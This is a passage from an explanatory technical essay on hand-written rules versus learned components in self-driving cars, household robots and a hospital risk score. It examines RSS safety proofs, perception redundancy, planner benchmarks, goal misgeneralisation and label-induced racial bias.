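The simplest case is a single lane in which one car follows another and neither reverses. The follower must leave a gap long enough to stop in, even if the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time it may accelerate by at most a, and afterwards it must brake by at least b. B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which counts in the follower's favour.

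Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The follower covers 10.25 metres while responding and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 ≈ 55.1 metres to stop, and the front car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

When the gap falls below d_min, the follower must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. After its response time, it must brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the gap is unsafe.

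The proof that such a car never hits the one in front uses induction over time. The follower sets off with a safe gap. If the gap later shrinks to d_min, the formula guarantees that a proper response will either restore a safe gap or bring the follower to a halt without contact. After a halt, the follower sets off again only when the gap is safe, so the same argument applies each time the gap shrinks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof for the lengthwise direction.

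The parameters also reflect a judgment about acceptable risk. If B were infinite, the follower would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example would grow to 65.4 metres, too long for traffic to flow normally. If B is too low, a car ahead may brake harder than the formula allows for, and the proof fails even with perfect perception. The paper calls for regulators to set such values. Regulators can read this trade-off and change it, as defenders of hand-specified goals would hope.

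### Where the proof needs correct perception

The formula uses the real cars' speeds and the real gap between them, so the proof covers only a car that knows these values. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn from the rules to the program that chooses actions, they explicitly assume a "utopic sensing state" that represents the surroundings faithfully. They later name sensing mistakes, along with hardware and software failures, as ways a provably safe car could still cause an accident.

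Suppose that in the example the perception module reports 20 m/s for the car in front, which is really doing 15. The front car's braking distance is then 15²/16 ≈ 14.1 metres instead of 25, and the safe gap is about 51.3 metres. The follower applies the rule correctly to the reported speed and keeps a gap of 40.4 metres, which is 11 metres too short. If the front car now brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower brakes no harder than the required 4, the follower hits it at about 9 m/s (21 mph). The follower could still avoid the crash by braking at 8 m/s², but the rule no longer guarantees its safety.

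This is a false belief, though a module that always overestimated speeds in this way would have the same effect as a laxer following rule. Engineers can guard against errors of a known size. If they assume the speed reading may be off by up to 5 m/s, they can have the car calculate with the lowest speed in that range and keep a distance of 51.3 metres. This margin doesn't help if the module misses the front car altogether, because the formula then has no car to apply to.

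RSS does account for one kind of missing information. Where a building or parked van blocks the view, the car must allow for something emerging from behind it at any reasonable speed. This works because the car can identify which areas are hidden. When a perception module misses a pedestrian in plain view, it reports the spot as empty road, so the rule for hidden areas does not apply.

Small measurement errors can also matter a great deal. In an example from the same paper, a car travelling at 30 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane and the car cannot change lanes, the car must immediately brake at 3 m/s². If the vehicle is on the roadside, the car need not brake hard. An error of 5 metres, or 3.3% of the distance, can make one scene look like the other. For ordinary driving, the paper therefore judges perception by its effect on decisions.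 If Q(s, a) is the quality of action a in the true scene s, the action chosen from the reported scene must score within ε of the best action, except with some small probability δ. Both actions are scored in the true scene, so this measures how far the effective objective departs from the intended one.

### A billion hours of testing

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a numerical safety target for perception. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Dangerous perception errors should therefore occur less than once in a billion hours. Testing that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, which they equate to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

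*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from German accident figures. It estimates that people would have to label at least 1.5 trillion camera images to prove a perception system safer than human drivers, which would cost more than a trillion euros.

Mobileye's solution is redundancy. Suppose three subsystems, built separately on different technologies, each decide whether a situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each misses with probability p per hour, and their errors are independent, a given pair misses together with probability p². If the errors are only roughly independent, that probability is at most cp², for some constant c. There are three pairs, so the majority misses with probability at most 3cp². False alarms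 can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. The same bound applies to them, so the total probability of either error is at most 6cp².

With c = 1 and p = 1 in 100,000, the total is 6 in 10 billion, which meets the target. Each subsystem then needs about 100,000 hours of testing instead of a billion. Engineers can use recorded drives for this, because the sensor data depends only slightly on how the car drives. They can't test a planner that way, because other drivers react to what it does, which is one reason the authors wanted a proof for the planning half.

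### Are the errors independent?

The saving depends on c. In the example, c can be no greater than about 1.7 before the total exceeds one in a billion. If two subsystems each miss with probability p, and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss with probability

p² + r p(1 − p).

If p is 1 in 100,000, the correlation must be below about 0.000007 to keep c below 1.7. If two subsystems failed together even slightly more often than chance, the system would miss the target.

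Gottschalk and colleagues measured such correlations between neural networks on simple image-classification tasks. They varied the training data, architecture and starting weights, but even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of an object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, though the networks were still far from independent.

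At a correlation of 0.60, two subsystems that each miss once in 100,000 hours would miss together about six times in a million hours. A majority vote would be hardly better than a single subsystem, and at least 6,000 times worse than the target. That correlation can't be applied directly to cars, because it comes from toy tasks on which networks err far more often than once in 100,000 hours. Mobileye's case for independence also rests on physical differences between sensors, which the toy sensors hardly imitate. Bad weather impairs a camera but not a radar, and stray metal objects can confuse a radar but not a camera. In fog, a camera may miss an object, while a lidar is more likely to report one that isn't there.

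Using different sensors doesn't remove every common cause of failure, however. A person lying down or partly hidden is hard for several sensors to detect, as the Cruise crash showed, and recognisers trained on similar data may all lack unusual examples. Testing can't easily show whether subsystems fail independently, either. Two independent subsystems at this level would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, so measuring their joint failures directly would take more driving than the test that redundancy was meant to replace.

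Mobileye now describes two perception subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. It calculates the chance of missing a critical object by multiplying the two subsystems' separate chances, which assumes that their failures are fully independent. According to Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, this approach would cut the test data needed from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

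The company has also changed how it states its overall aim. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require a failure rate no higher than that of human drivers and, separately, the elimination of unreasonable risks. Rules like RSS still have a role under the second requirement, because a car with an excellent average safety record could still take risks that nobody would forgive in a human driver.

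### How well hand-written planners drive

RSS limits what a car may do, but another program must still choose a path through traffic. In 2023, most research on learned planners started from the claim that hand-written ones generalise badly. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested that claim on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving.

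In nuPlan's closed-loop tests the planner drives the simulated car for 15 seconds, and its mistakes have consequences. It earns up to 100 points for progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance, and usually gets zero for a scenario in which it causes a collision. Other traffic either replays its recorded movements or reacts to the car by means of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). This is a formula more than twenty years old that sets a car's acceleration to

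a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²],

where v is its speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap it should keep. People choose a, v₀, s* and δ by hand.

Used as a planner, this old formula scored 76 in replayed traffic and 77 in reactive traffic, while the best learned planner that Dauner and colleagues tested scored 73 and 72. They then extended the formula into a better rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, which scored 93 and 92. PDM-Closed finds the centre line of the lane it should follow and predicts that everyone else will keep a constant velocity. It tries five target speeds at three positions across the lane, simulates the fifteen resulting paths for four seconds, and picks the one that scores best on traffic rules, progress and comfort. If even that path leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes.

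A version with an added learned network won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams, but the network corrected only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car never used for steering. When the researchers had the network correct the whole path, the score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

The simulator gave these planners detailed maps and the positions of other road users, without the errors that a car's own perception would make. The result therefore supports hand-written decision logic under the same condition as the RSS proof. PDM-Closed also benefited from a hand-written scoring function that closely resembled the one nuPlan used to judge it, whereas nobody has such a formula for good driving on real streets. PDM-Closed also never changed lanes.

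Learned planners have since caught up with rule-based ones in reactive traffic, and the best results come from combining the two. The scores in the table are from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), except those for PlanCNN, the best learned planner in the 2023 comparison. The last column gives scores on interPlan, a harder set of unusual situations such as crashed cars and jaywalkers.

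| Planner | Type | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | hand-written | 75.6 | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 73 | 72 | – |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | – | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive* | learned, with hand-written selection | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | learned and hand-written together | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

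GIGAFLOW learned entirely by driving among copies of itself in simulation, without nuPlan's recordings, and it beat PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. Hand-written planners have also improved. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents a new rule-based planner that clearly outperforms PDM-Closed, and reports that many learned planners still struggle to match the reliability of rules in closed-loop tests.

Some of the older advantage came from the test itself. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the formula-driven traffic with more realistic, learned traffic, rule-based and hybrid planners scored lower and learned planners scored higher. PDM-Closed extends the formula that had driven the other cars, which may have made them unusually easy for it to deal with. Comparisons of learned planners also differ in which planners they exclude. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) leaves out those that rely heavily on hand-written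 corrections, because their scores make it hard to tell how good the learned part is.

### A learned planner with a hand-written check

Le Large and colleagues separated the effects of planning and checking. Their system, Mosaic, takes one path from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive*. A hand-written verifier rejects any path on which it predicts that the car will cause a collision within two seconds. If it rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop. If both paths pass, a hand-written score picks the better one. Adding the verifier reduced the number of collisions Mosaic caused in 1,118 scenarios from 40 to 16. Each planner alone, with its original, weaker safety check, had caused 25.

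The researchers examined all 16 cases. Five started in or just before an unavoidable collision, and two were really the other driver's fault. Another five involved ghost objects or unstable detections that nuPlan replayed as if they were real, so even the simulator's supposedly correct descriptions contained perception errors. The last four came from perception noise or from the verifier's assumption that everyone keeps a constant velocity.

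Mosaic compared the two proposed paths using a goal that people had written as a score, but in 52.6% of time steps both paths scored the same, and Mosaic took the learned planner's path by default. The learned path scored higher in another 18.6% of steps, so a trained network supplied the car's path about 70% of the time.

### What companies run at the end of 2026

Tesla has moved furthest from hand-written driving rules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company once preferred explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla replaced the old code with an end-to-end network. Wayve, a British company, also trained one model for the whole driving task, and argues that this model adapts more easily to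 new cities.

Elluswamy's remark challenges the hope for hand-specified goals more directly than any perception error does, because that hope assumes people can write the goal down. RSS gives a formula for following distances, which depend mostly on physics, but it is harder to write one for how long to wait behind a delivery van or how much room to give a nervous cyclist. A trained network can learn such judgments from examples of good driving, but then nobody can look up its goal.

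Waymo's approach falls between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Waymo can train the model end to end, but it also outputs explicit objects and road features, which can be used to check a path while the car is driving. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation.

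Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer in the car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, acting as a "hard backstop". It describes this layer as AI-based and includes reinforcement learning among the layer's techniques. The physical and traffic laws come from outside the training, but at least part of the judgment about whether a path satisfies them is learned. The driving model also produces signals used to validate its own paths, so the layer may not be fully independent of the system it checks.

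Mobileye keeps more of its rules in written form. Its *Compound AI* combines learned components with RSS, which it presents as safety principles that "don't need to be learned". The 2017 paper already allowed this combination. It left open how a car chooses its actions as long as they respect the rules, and suggested machine learning for comparing manoeuvres.

NVIDIA sells a similar arrangement to carmakers. Its Alpamayo models reason step by step about camera input and choose a path, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes Halos, a safety system that pairs Alpamayo with independent checks. According to Turing Post, Ali Kani of NVIDIA describes two stacks running in parallel. One learns the whole driving task from data, and the other, a classical stack, provides redundancy, verification and explicit guardrails.

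### What a safety layer guarantees

When a layer of hand-written rules checks the paths that a learned planner proposes, it relies on the perception module's description of the scene because it has no direct access to the real one. If the layer's code is correct, every path the car follows is guaranteed to obey the rules in the described scene. The guarantee applies to the real scene only where the description is accurate enough about the features that the rules refer to.

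The rule layer can still make driving much safer. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once in 100 hours through its own faults, and the perception module misses an important object once in 10,000 hours. If the planner and the layer use the same description of the scene, the layer can stop all the dangerous paths caused by the planner's faults, but none of those caused by missed objects. Dangerous driving becomes about a hundred times rarer. Better rules could not reduce it further, because the remaining dangers come from objects missing from the description the layer checks.

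A layer with its own sensors and recognition software, such as a parallel classical stack might have, could catch some of those cases. The number depends on how often the two perception systems miss the same thing, a correlation that Mobileye needs to be very small.

The layer also restricts what a planner with a misgeneralised goal can do, but it doesn't correct the goal. Suppose a planner was meant to follow the route but learned to follow the car ahead, because the two usually coincided in training. RSS would keep it at a safe distance from that car, but the planner could still pass every collision check and drive to the wrong address. To catch the wrong goal, engineers would have to anticipate this failure and add a rule about the route.

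If the layer is trained, as Waymo's at least partly is, people have to test what it forbids, just as they test the planner. A trained layer may judge complicated scenes more accurately than hand-written code, but like the planner, it could make mistakes because of a coincidence in its training data.

Every layer also needs a safe fallback when it rejects a path, usually braking. In Mosaic's simulations, emergency braking occurred in only 0.12% of time steps. On real roads, frequent false alarms would pressure engineers to make the layer more lenient, as they did at Uber before the Tempe crash.

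## Household robots built from learned recognition and hand-written control

A household robot can usually stop without endangering anyone, unlike a car in traffic, but it has to recognize a wider range of objects. Driving rules refer to a fairly short list of things, such as vehicles, pedestrians and lanes, while somebody at home may ask for a tennis ball, an inhaler or a jar of hair cream. Nobody can write recognition rules for everything a person might ask for, so the learned part has to detect objects and match them to the words people use.

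### How a robot fetches a cup

In *OK-Robot*, Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024) built a robot that fetches objects, using existing trained networks and their own control code. Someone first films the room with an iPhone that also records depth. A trained detector finds the objects in each frame, and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, represents each object as a vector (a list of numbers). The software stores these vectors in a three-dimensional map of the room, divided into 5-centimetre cubes.

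When a user asks for a silver cup, CLIP also turns the words into a vector, q. Let m_v be the vector stored at cube v. The robot's target is the cube that best matches the request:

v* = argmax over v of q · m_v

Hand-written code handles most of the remaining steps. A formula scores each place where the robot could stand, with penalties for being too far from the target, too close to it or near an obstacle, and a standard search algorithm finds a path to the best one. A second trained network then generates possible grips for whatever is in view, and a third outlines the requested object. A rule keeps only the grips inside that outline and ranks horizontal ones higher because small calibration errors affect them less. The robot picks the object up, carries it to the place the user named, which it finds in the same way, and drops it.

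The steps always run in this order, and no step checks the result of the one before it. The control code contains no concept of a cup. Its goal is to move whatever is at v* to the drop-off point, and only the trained networks connect that goal to what the user asked for.

### Simulated homes and real ones

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) had earlier tested only the first part of such an errand, finding the object. The robot started in a home it had no map of and had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. It succeeded if it stopped within a metre of the object after at most 200 steps and 20 collisions. The researchers ran three systems through the same 60 trials in six homes, which took about 45 hours.

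The classical system had a trained recogniser, which labelled objects on a map, and hand-written rules for everything else. It kept going to the nearest unexplored area until the target appeared on the map, then planned a path to it. The modular system was the same except that a trained network chose where to explore, so training also shaped some of its decisions. The end-to-end system used a network trained on human demonstrations in a simulator to turn camera images and the target's name into movements.

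| System | What it learned | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | recognition | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | recognition and where to explore | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end, best version in simulation | the whole task | 77% | 0 of 10 trials, in one home |
| End-to-end, version tested in all six homes | the whole task | 48% | 23% |

The end-to-end network that Gervet and colleagues chose for real homes lost about half its success rate there, falling from 48% in simulation to 23%. They summarise the result as a fall from 77% to 23%, but the 77% belongs to a different network. They had tried four versions in one real home and chosen the one that did best there, which was the worst of the four in simulation. The other two systems did slightly better in real homes than in simulation.

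The main cause was that simulated rooms, which come from 3D scans, do not look quite like a camera's view of a real room. When the researchers trained a recogniser on simulated images and tested it on real ones, its average precision fell from 0.45 to 0.10. The end-to-end network took images as input, so the difference affected every movement it chose, and errors accumulated over a long search. The modular system's exploration network received only a map of labelled objects, which looks much the same in simulation and reality. Engineers could also give the modular system a recogniser trained on real photographs without retraining anything else.

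The classical system comes closest to confining learning to perception, and the researchers list a cause for each of its 12 failures in real homes. Errors in perception caused nine: three involved reflections in mirrors or televisions, three noisy depth readings and three misrecognised objects. In the other three, the robot ran out of steps while looking for a toilet because its hand-written search always went to the nearest unexplored area, even when a toilet was unlikely to be there. Those three failures resulted from a slow search, not from a false belief or a wrong goal.

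The result for end-to-end learning is out of date. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network trained to turn images and an instruction directly into motor commands. *MolmoB0T* (2026) presents a VLA trained on large-scale simulation. It succeeded in 90% of 30 trials in a workroom, compared with 27% for π0.5-DROID, a VLA fine-tuned on demonstrations with real robots. The trials involved moving objects, which is a different task from searching a house, but they show that an end-to-end system trained in simulation can now perform well in a real room.

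### OK-Robot's failures, module by module

OK-Robot had to find objects and pick them up. The winner of a 2023 competition for this kind of task succeeded 33% of the time. Liu and colleagues ran 171 trials in ten homes, and their robot completed 58.5% of its tasks when they left the rooms as they were. Its success rate rose to 82.4% after they cleared away clutter, improved the wording of requests and left out objects that were too large, slippery or transparent.

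The most common single cause of failure was the map returning the wrong object or place, which happened in 9.3% of trials. Bad grips caused failure in 8.0% of trials, and hardware problems in 7.5%. Tidying up reduced navigation failures, which include wrong results from the map, from 15% to 4%, and failures in picking things up from 25% to 13%.

Such failures compound because every module has to work for an errand to succeed. If three modules each work 80% of the time and fail independently, the robot completes 0.8³ ≈ 51% of its errands.

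The experimenters checked the object locations the map returned before sending the robot out, and removed the objects whose locations were wrong. They counted these errors as navigation failures, but the robot did not go on to fetch the wrong things. Without that check, the control code would not have stopped the robot from doing so.

### Modular robots against VLAs

Modular robots now compete with VLAs trained on far more robot data than Gervet and colleagues had. In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a modular system of the same name against π0.5-DROID, a VLA trained on 350 hours of demonstrations. TiPToP needed no robot training data. Its trained networks use one stereo image of a table to estimate depth, outline the objects and propose grips. A planner then searches for a sequence of picks and places that the arm can carry out without collisions. If a drinks can blocks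 the crackers, the planner adds a step to move the can.

| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple picking and placing | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| The same among distracting objects | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Requests that need interpreting, such as "the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All tasks | 98 of 165 (59%) | 55 of 165 (33%) |

TiPToP's developers ran some of these trials themselves. In the 75 trials that an outside team ran, TiPToP's lead was narrower but still clear, with 42 successes to the VLA's 27. TiPToP was also faster on most of the tasks the researchers timed. In the simplest, it put crackers on a tray in an average of 15 seconds, including planning, while the VLA took 32. The VLA did better when a grip slipped because it could try again, whereas TiPToP takes one picture at the start and carries out the whole plan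 without looking again.

A VLA can outperform TiPToP if it has trained on the kind of task in the test. On *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, TiPToP succeeded in 46.1% of 9,000 trials, using exact depth data from the simulator. The best VLA without training data from the benchmark's simulators scored 41.3%, and the best one with such data scored 60.1%. TiPToP had the highest success rate of any system at putting one object next to another, at 38.0%. *Atomic Policy* (2026) has since reported 48.5% on that task for a hybrid system, in which a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures in words) plans and checks the work of a VLA. That test used only 20 scenes, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

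Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, measured energy use as well as success. A simulated robot arm played Towers of Hanoi with blocks, moving a tower from one platform to another without ever placing a larger block on a smaller one. A system with a symbolic planner and trained motor skills solved the three-block game in 95% of trials, compared with 34% for the better of two versions of π0, an older VLA. With four blocks, which appeared in neither system's training games, the planning system succeeded in 78% of trials and the VLA in none. Fine-tuning that VLA took 40 hours and 68.5 megajoules, while training the planning system took 34 minutes and 0.85 megajoules, about 80 times less energy. The planning system also used about a tenth as much energy per three-block game. Towers of Hanoi suits a planner ideally because a few exact rules define it, so the gap would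 probably be smaller in an ordinary kitchen.

These results support explicit planning, but they are weaker evidence for hand-specified goals. In the Hanoi system, the user supplied the starting position and the goal, but the system learned the rules for legal moves from 50 demonstrations of stacking. If it had learned a rule wrongly, the planner could have reached the right final position through illegal moves. In TiPToP, a vision-language model translates the user's request into a formula such as On(crackers, tray), which the planner then tries to satisfy. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a similar division of labour and reports success rates of 94.5% to 99.5% in a simulated household. The system in *NS-VLA* (2026) is called neuro-symbolic, but the symbolic level that chooses each step is trained.

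Shen and colleagues also traced every failure in a separate set of 173 trials. Of the 55 failures, 31 came from bad grips and 13 from wrong object shapes. The vision-language model caused six by missing or misplacing objects, and the planner caused five by running out of time. Most of the wrong shapes came from another false assumption that people had written into the system, a shortcut that fills in hollows and so turns a banana into a solid lump.

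The planner is rarely the weakest part of other recent robots either. In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), a service robot produced valid plans for all ten of its tasks but completed only six. The failures the researchers examined came from errors in recognising objects and people or in estimating the robot's own position.

### The wrong object, fetched flawlessly

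Suppose a user asks OK-Robot for a red cup in a home that has only a blue one. The formula for v* always returns the best match, however poor. The robot may therefore drive to the blue cup, grip it securely and deliver it to the right table, just as it would if the user had asked for the blue cup.

The two robots differ in what they would do with better information. If the home did have a red cup and an engineer typed in its position, the first robot would fetch it, so by that test its error is a false belief. But the belief may be about the request rather than the room, because a trained network interprets both. OK-Robot failed when asked for a "grey eye glass box" and succeeded when asked for a "grey eyeglass box". The map had not changed, so the new wording must have made the difference by changing q. In ordinary terms, the robot at first misunderstood what the user wanted.

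Learning affects a household robot's goal more directly than it does in any of the driving cases. Uber's engineers wrote the car's goal in code, and the learned part supplied only facts about the street. A household robot receives part of its goal in words, and a trained network identifies what those words refer to. If the network consistently matches "red cup" to the blue cup, the robot will consistently pursue the wrong object. The robot still has no tendency to resist correction, and will use a corrected position as readily as the wrong one.

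Because the modules are separate, an engineer can find the fault in a few steps. The engineer first checks which object is at v*. If it is the blue cup, the matching went wrong before the robot moved. The engineer can then enter the red cup's position by hand to confirm that the control code works, and reword the request to see whether the map already contains the right object.

An automatic check could easily miss this kind of error. *NovaPlan* (2026) assigns each failed action to the first module whose output the next module cannot reliably use. That works for a distorted depth image, but the next module can use the position of a blue cup even if the request was for something else. Someone has to compare the cup with the request to find the error.

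*DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) fixed the fault without retraining the robot. The system uses its map to pick a location, then runs a second trained detector on the latest picture of that location to look for the requested object. If the detector finds nothing, the system answers "object not found" instead of returning the best match. The map also updates as people move things. The robot fetched and delivered 70% of objects in changing rooms, compared with 30% for a system with a fixed map.

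On a different set of errands, a later system in *Dynamic Resilient Spatio-Semantic Memory with Hybrid Localization for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) completed 62.5%, compared with 48.8% for DynaMem. The second detector can also make mistakes, and *HitMem* (2026) still lists confusion between similar objects as one of three typical failures.

VLAs also fetch the wrong object, and it is harder to find out why. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup and told a VLA to pick up the salad dressing. It reached for the soup. It might have mistaken the soup for dressing, or it might have learned to repeat a familiar movement whatever the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* favours the second explanation, and an experiment in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) supports it. When researchers gave another VLA a blank instruction, its score on a set of object-handling tasks hardly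 changed, so it cannot have relied much on the words.

Duggan and colleagues came close to testing a VLA with correct information. They gave one version of π0 the right instruction for each move of the four-block game. The first block should have gone on the middle platform, but the model appeared to repeat the three-block routine, which starts with the right-hand platform. This resembles the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, since the correct instruction did not change the behaviour. Clumsiness may also have contributed, because this version completed only about 60% of single moves. The researchers could not separate the two causes, which an engineer could do with OK-Robot.

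### Tasks that nobody has written down

A planner can pursue only goals that its symbols can express. TiPToP began with a single relation, On(a, b), and its developers added others for holding an object and placing it near another. In less than a day, they added whiteboard wiping by writing two new symbols, a planning rule, and a controller for the arm. TiPToP still can't open or close things. Shen and colleagues suggest using trained policies for that, and also for folding and for handling cables, where the robot has to keep reacting to how the material moves. People would then have to specify when each policy applies and what it achieves, or have the system learn that as well.

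*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) criticizes modular robots because they are usually limited to predefined tasks and need a lot of engineering for new ones. TiPToP's whiteboard skill suggests that adding one skill can take little work. But a household robot needs many skills, and some requests depend on judgments that are hard to express in symbols.

TiPToP's instructions to its vision-language model include the example "Throw away the trash", with an empty crisp packet, an empty can, a full bottle and several full chocolate bars on the table. The planner can express the goal of putting an object in the bin, but the trained model has to decide which objects are rubbish. An engineer therefore can't tell from the planner's code alone whether the robot will throw away the chocolate.

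The same instructions tell the model to leave out anything irrelevant to the task and give people in the scene as an example. The planner might therefore not try to avoid a person who leaned over the table.

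## A hospital risk score whose training label changed the goal

A household robot gets part of its goal from a trained network that works out what the user's words refer to. A goal can also enter through the training label, the recorded quantity that developers train a model to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that wanted to give extra care to the patients who needed it most. Its software ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost.

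### How the hospital chose patients

Many US health systems run care-management programmes for people with complex illnesses. The programmes pay for dedicated nurses and extra appointments, so places are limited. Hospitals use commercial software to decide whom to consider. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* identifies the software in the study as a product of Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

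The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to calculate a risk score for the following year. It did not use race. Under a fixed rule, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and for those above the 55th, the software sent information to their doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

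The rule is reasonable if the score measures need, and an engineer who reviewed only the rule would have had no reason to change it. The maker had fitted the software to past data, using each patient's total medical spending in the following year as the label. Obermeyer and colleagues had access to this training objective. An industry analyst told Fierce Healthcare that the product was a rules-based system and not AI, which may describe the finished software but not how it was made.

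### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their health records and insurance claims. They compared Black and White patients who had the same score.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Medical measurements also showed more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients than in White patients with equal scores, so the gap did not depend only on how doctors record diagnoses.

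The two groups' costs, however, were nearly the same at every score. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The score had predicted spending accurately for both groups, but spending was a poor guide to how ill they were. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, such as transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

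A simple model shows why an accurate score could not avoid the problem. Let H be a patient's number of chronic conditions, k the yearly spending per condition, and τ the predicted cost at which the rule refers someone. The rule refers a patient when

kH ≥ τ, or H ≥ τ/k.

Suppose τ is $8,000, k is $2,000 for White patients and $1,600 for Black patients, and the predicted costs are all correct. A White patient then qualifies with four conditions, while a Black patient needs five.

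The real averages at the automatic threshold imply an effective objective in which a condition in a Black patient counted for about 79% (3.8/4.8) as much as one in a White patient. The score introduced this weight, which nobody had written into the rule, by accurately reproducing the difference in spending.

### A true belief about the wrong quantity

If the score is supposed to represent cost, giving the decision rule the correct figures would change almost nothing, because the predictions were already close, but if it is supposed to represent need, replacing it with a true measure of illness would change who gets help. Waymo's damage score for utility poles left a similar ambiguity, but here the training label shows that the score represents cost. It estimated cost accurately, so the fault lay in ranking patients by cost when the aim was to find the neediest.

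UnitedHealth's response fits this reading. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". More accurate cost prediction would not have repaired this programme and could have made it worse, whereas a recogniser that misses pedestrians improves as it becomes more accurate at its training task.

*A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) compares a learned model called Franklin with HCC, an established way of predicting patients' costs. Franklin was far more accurate, including for Black patients. It placed 15.8% of Black patients in the lowest tenth of predicted cost, close to the 16.0% who belonged there based on actual spending, while HCC placed only 10.1% there. Medicare uses such predictions to adjust payments to insurers, so cost is a sensible label for that purpose.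 But if a hospital used Franklin instead of HCC to find people in need, it would put more Black patients at the bottom of its list, whether or not they were healthy.

### Changing only the label

To measure the effect on referrals, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without the racial gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

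*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes that increase to changing the label, but the simulation did not retrain any model. It also used diagnoses that doctors recorded later, which would not be available to a score calculated in advance. The increase is better evidence of the size of the disparity than of what a new algorithm would achieve.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested new labels by training three models in the same way, without race as an input. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

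| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
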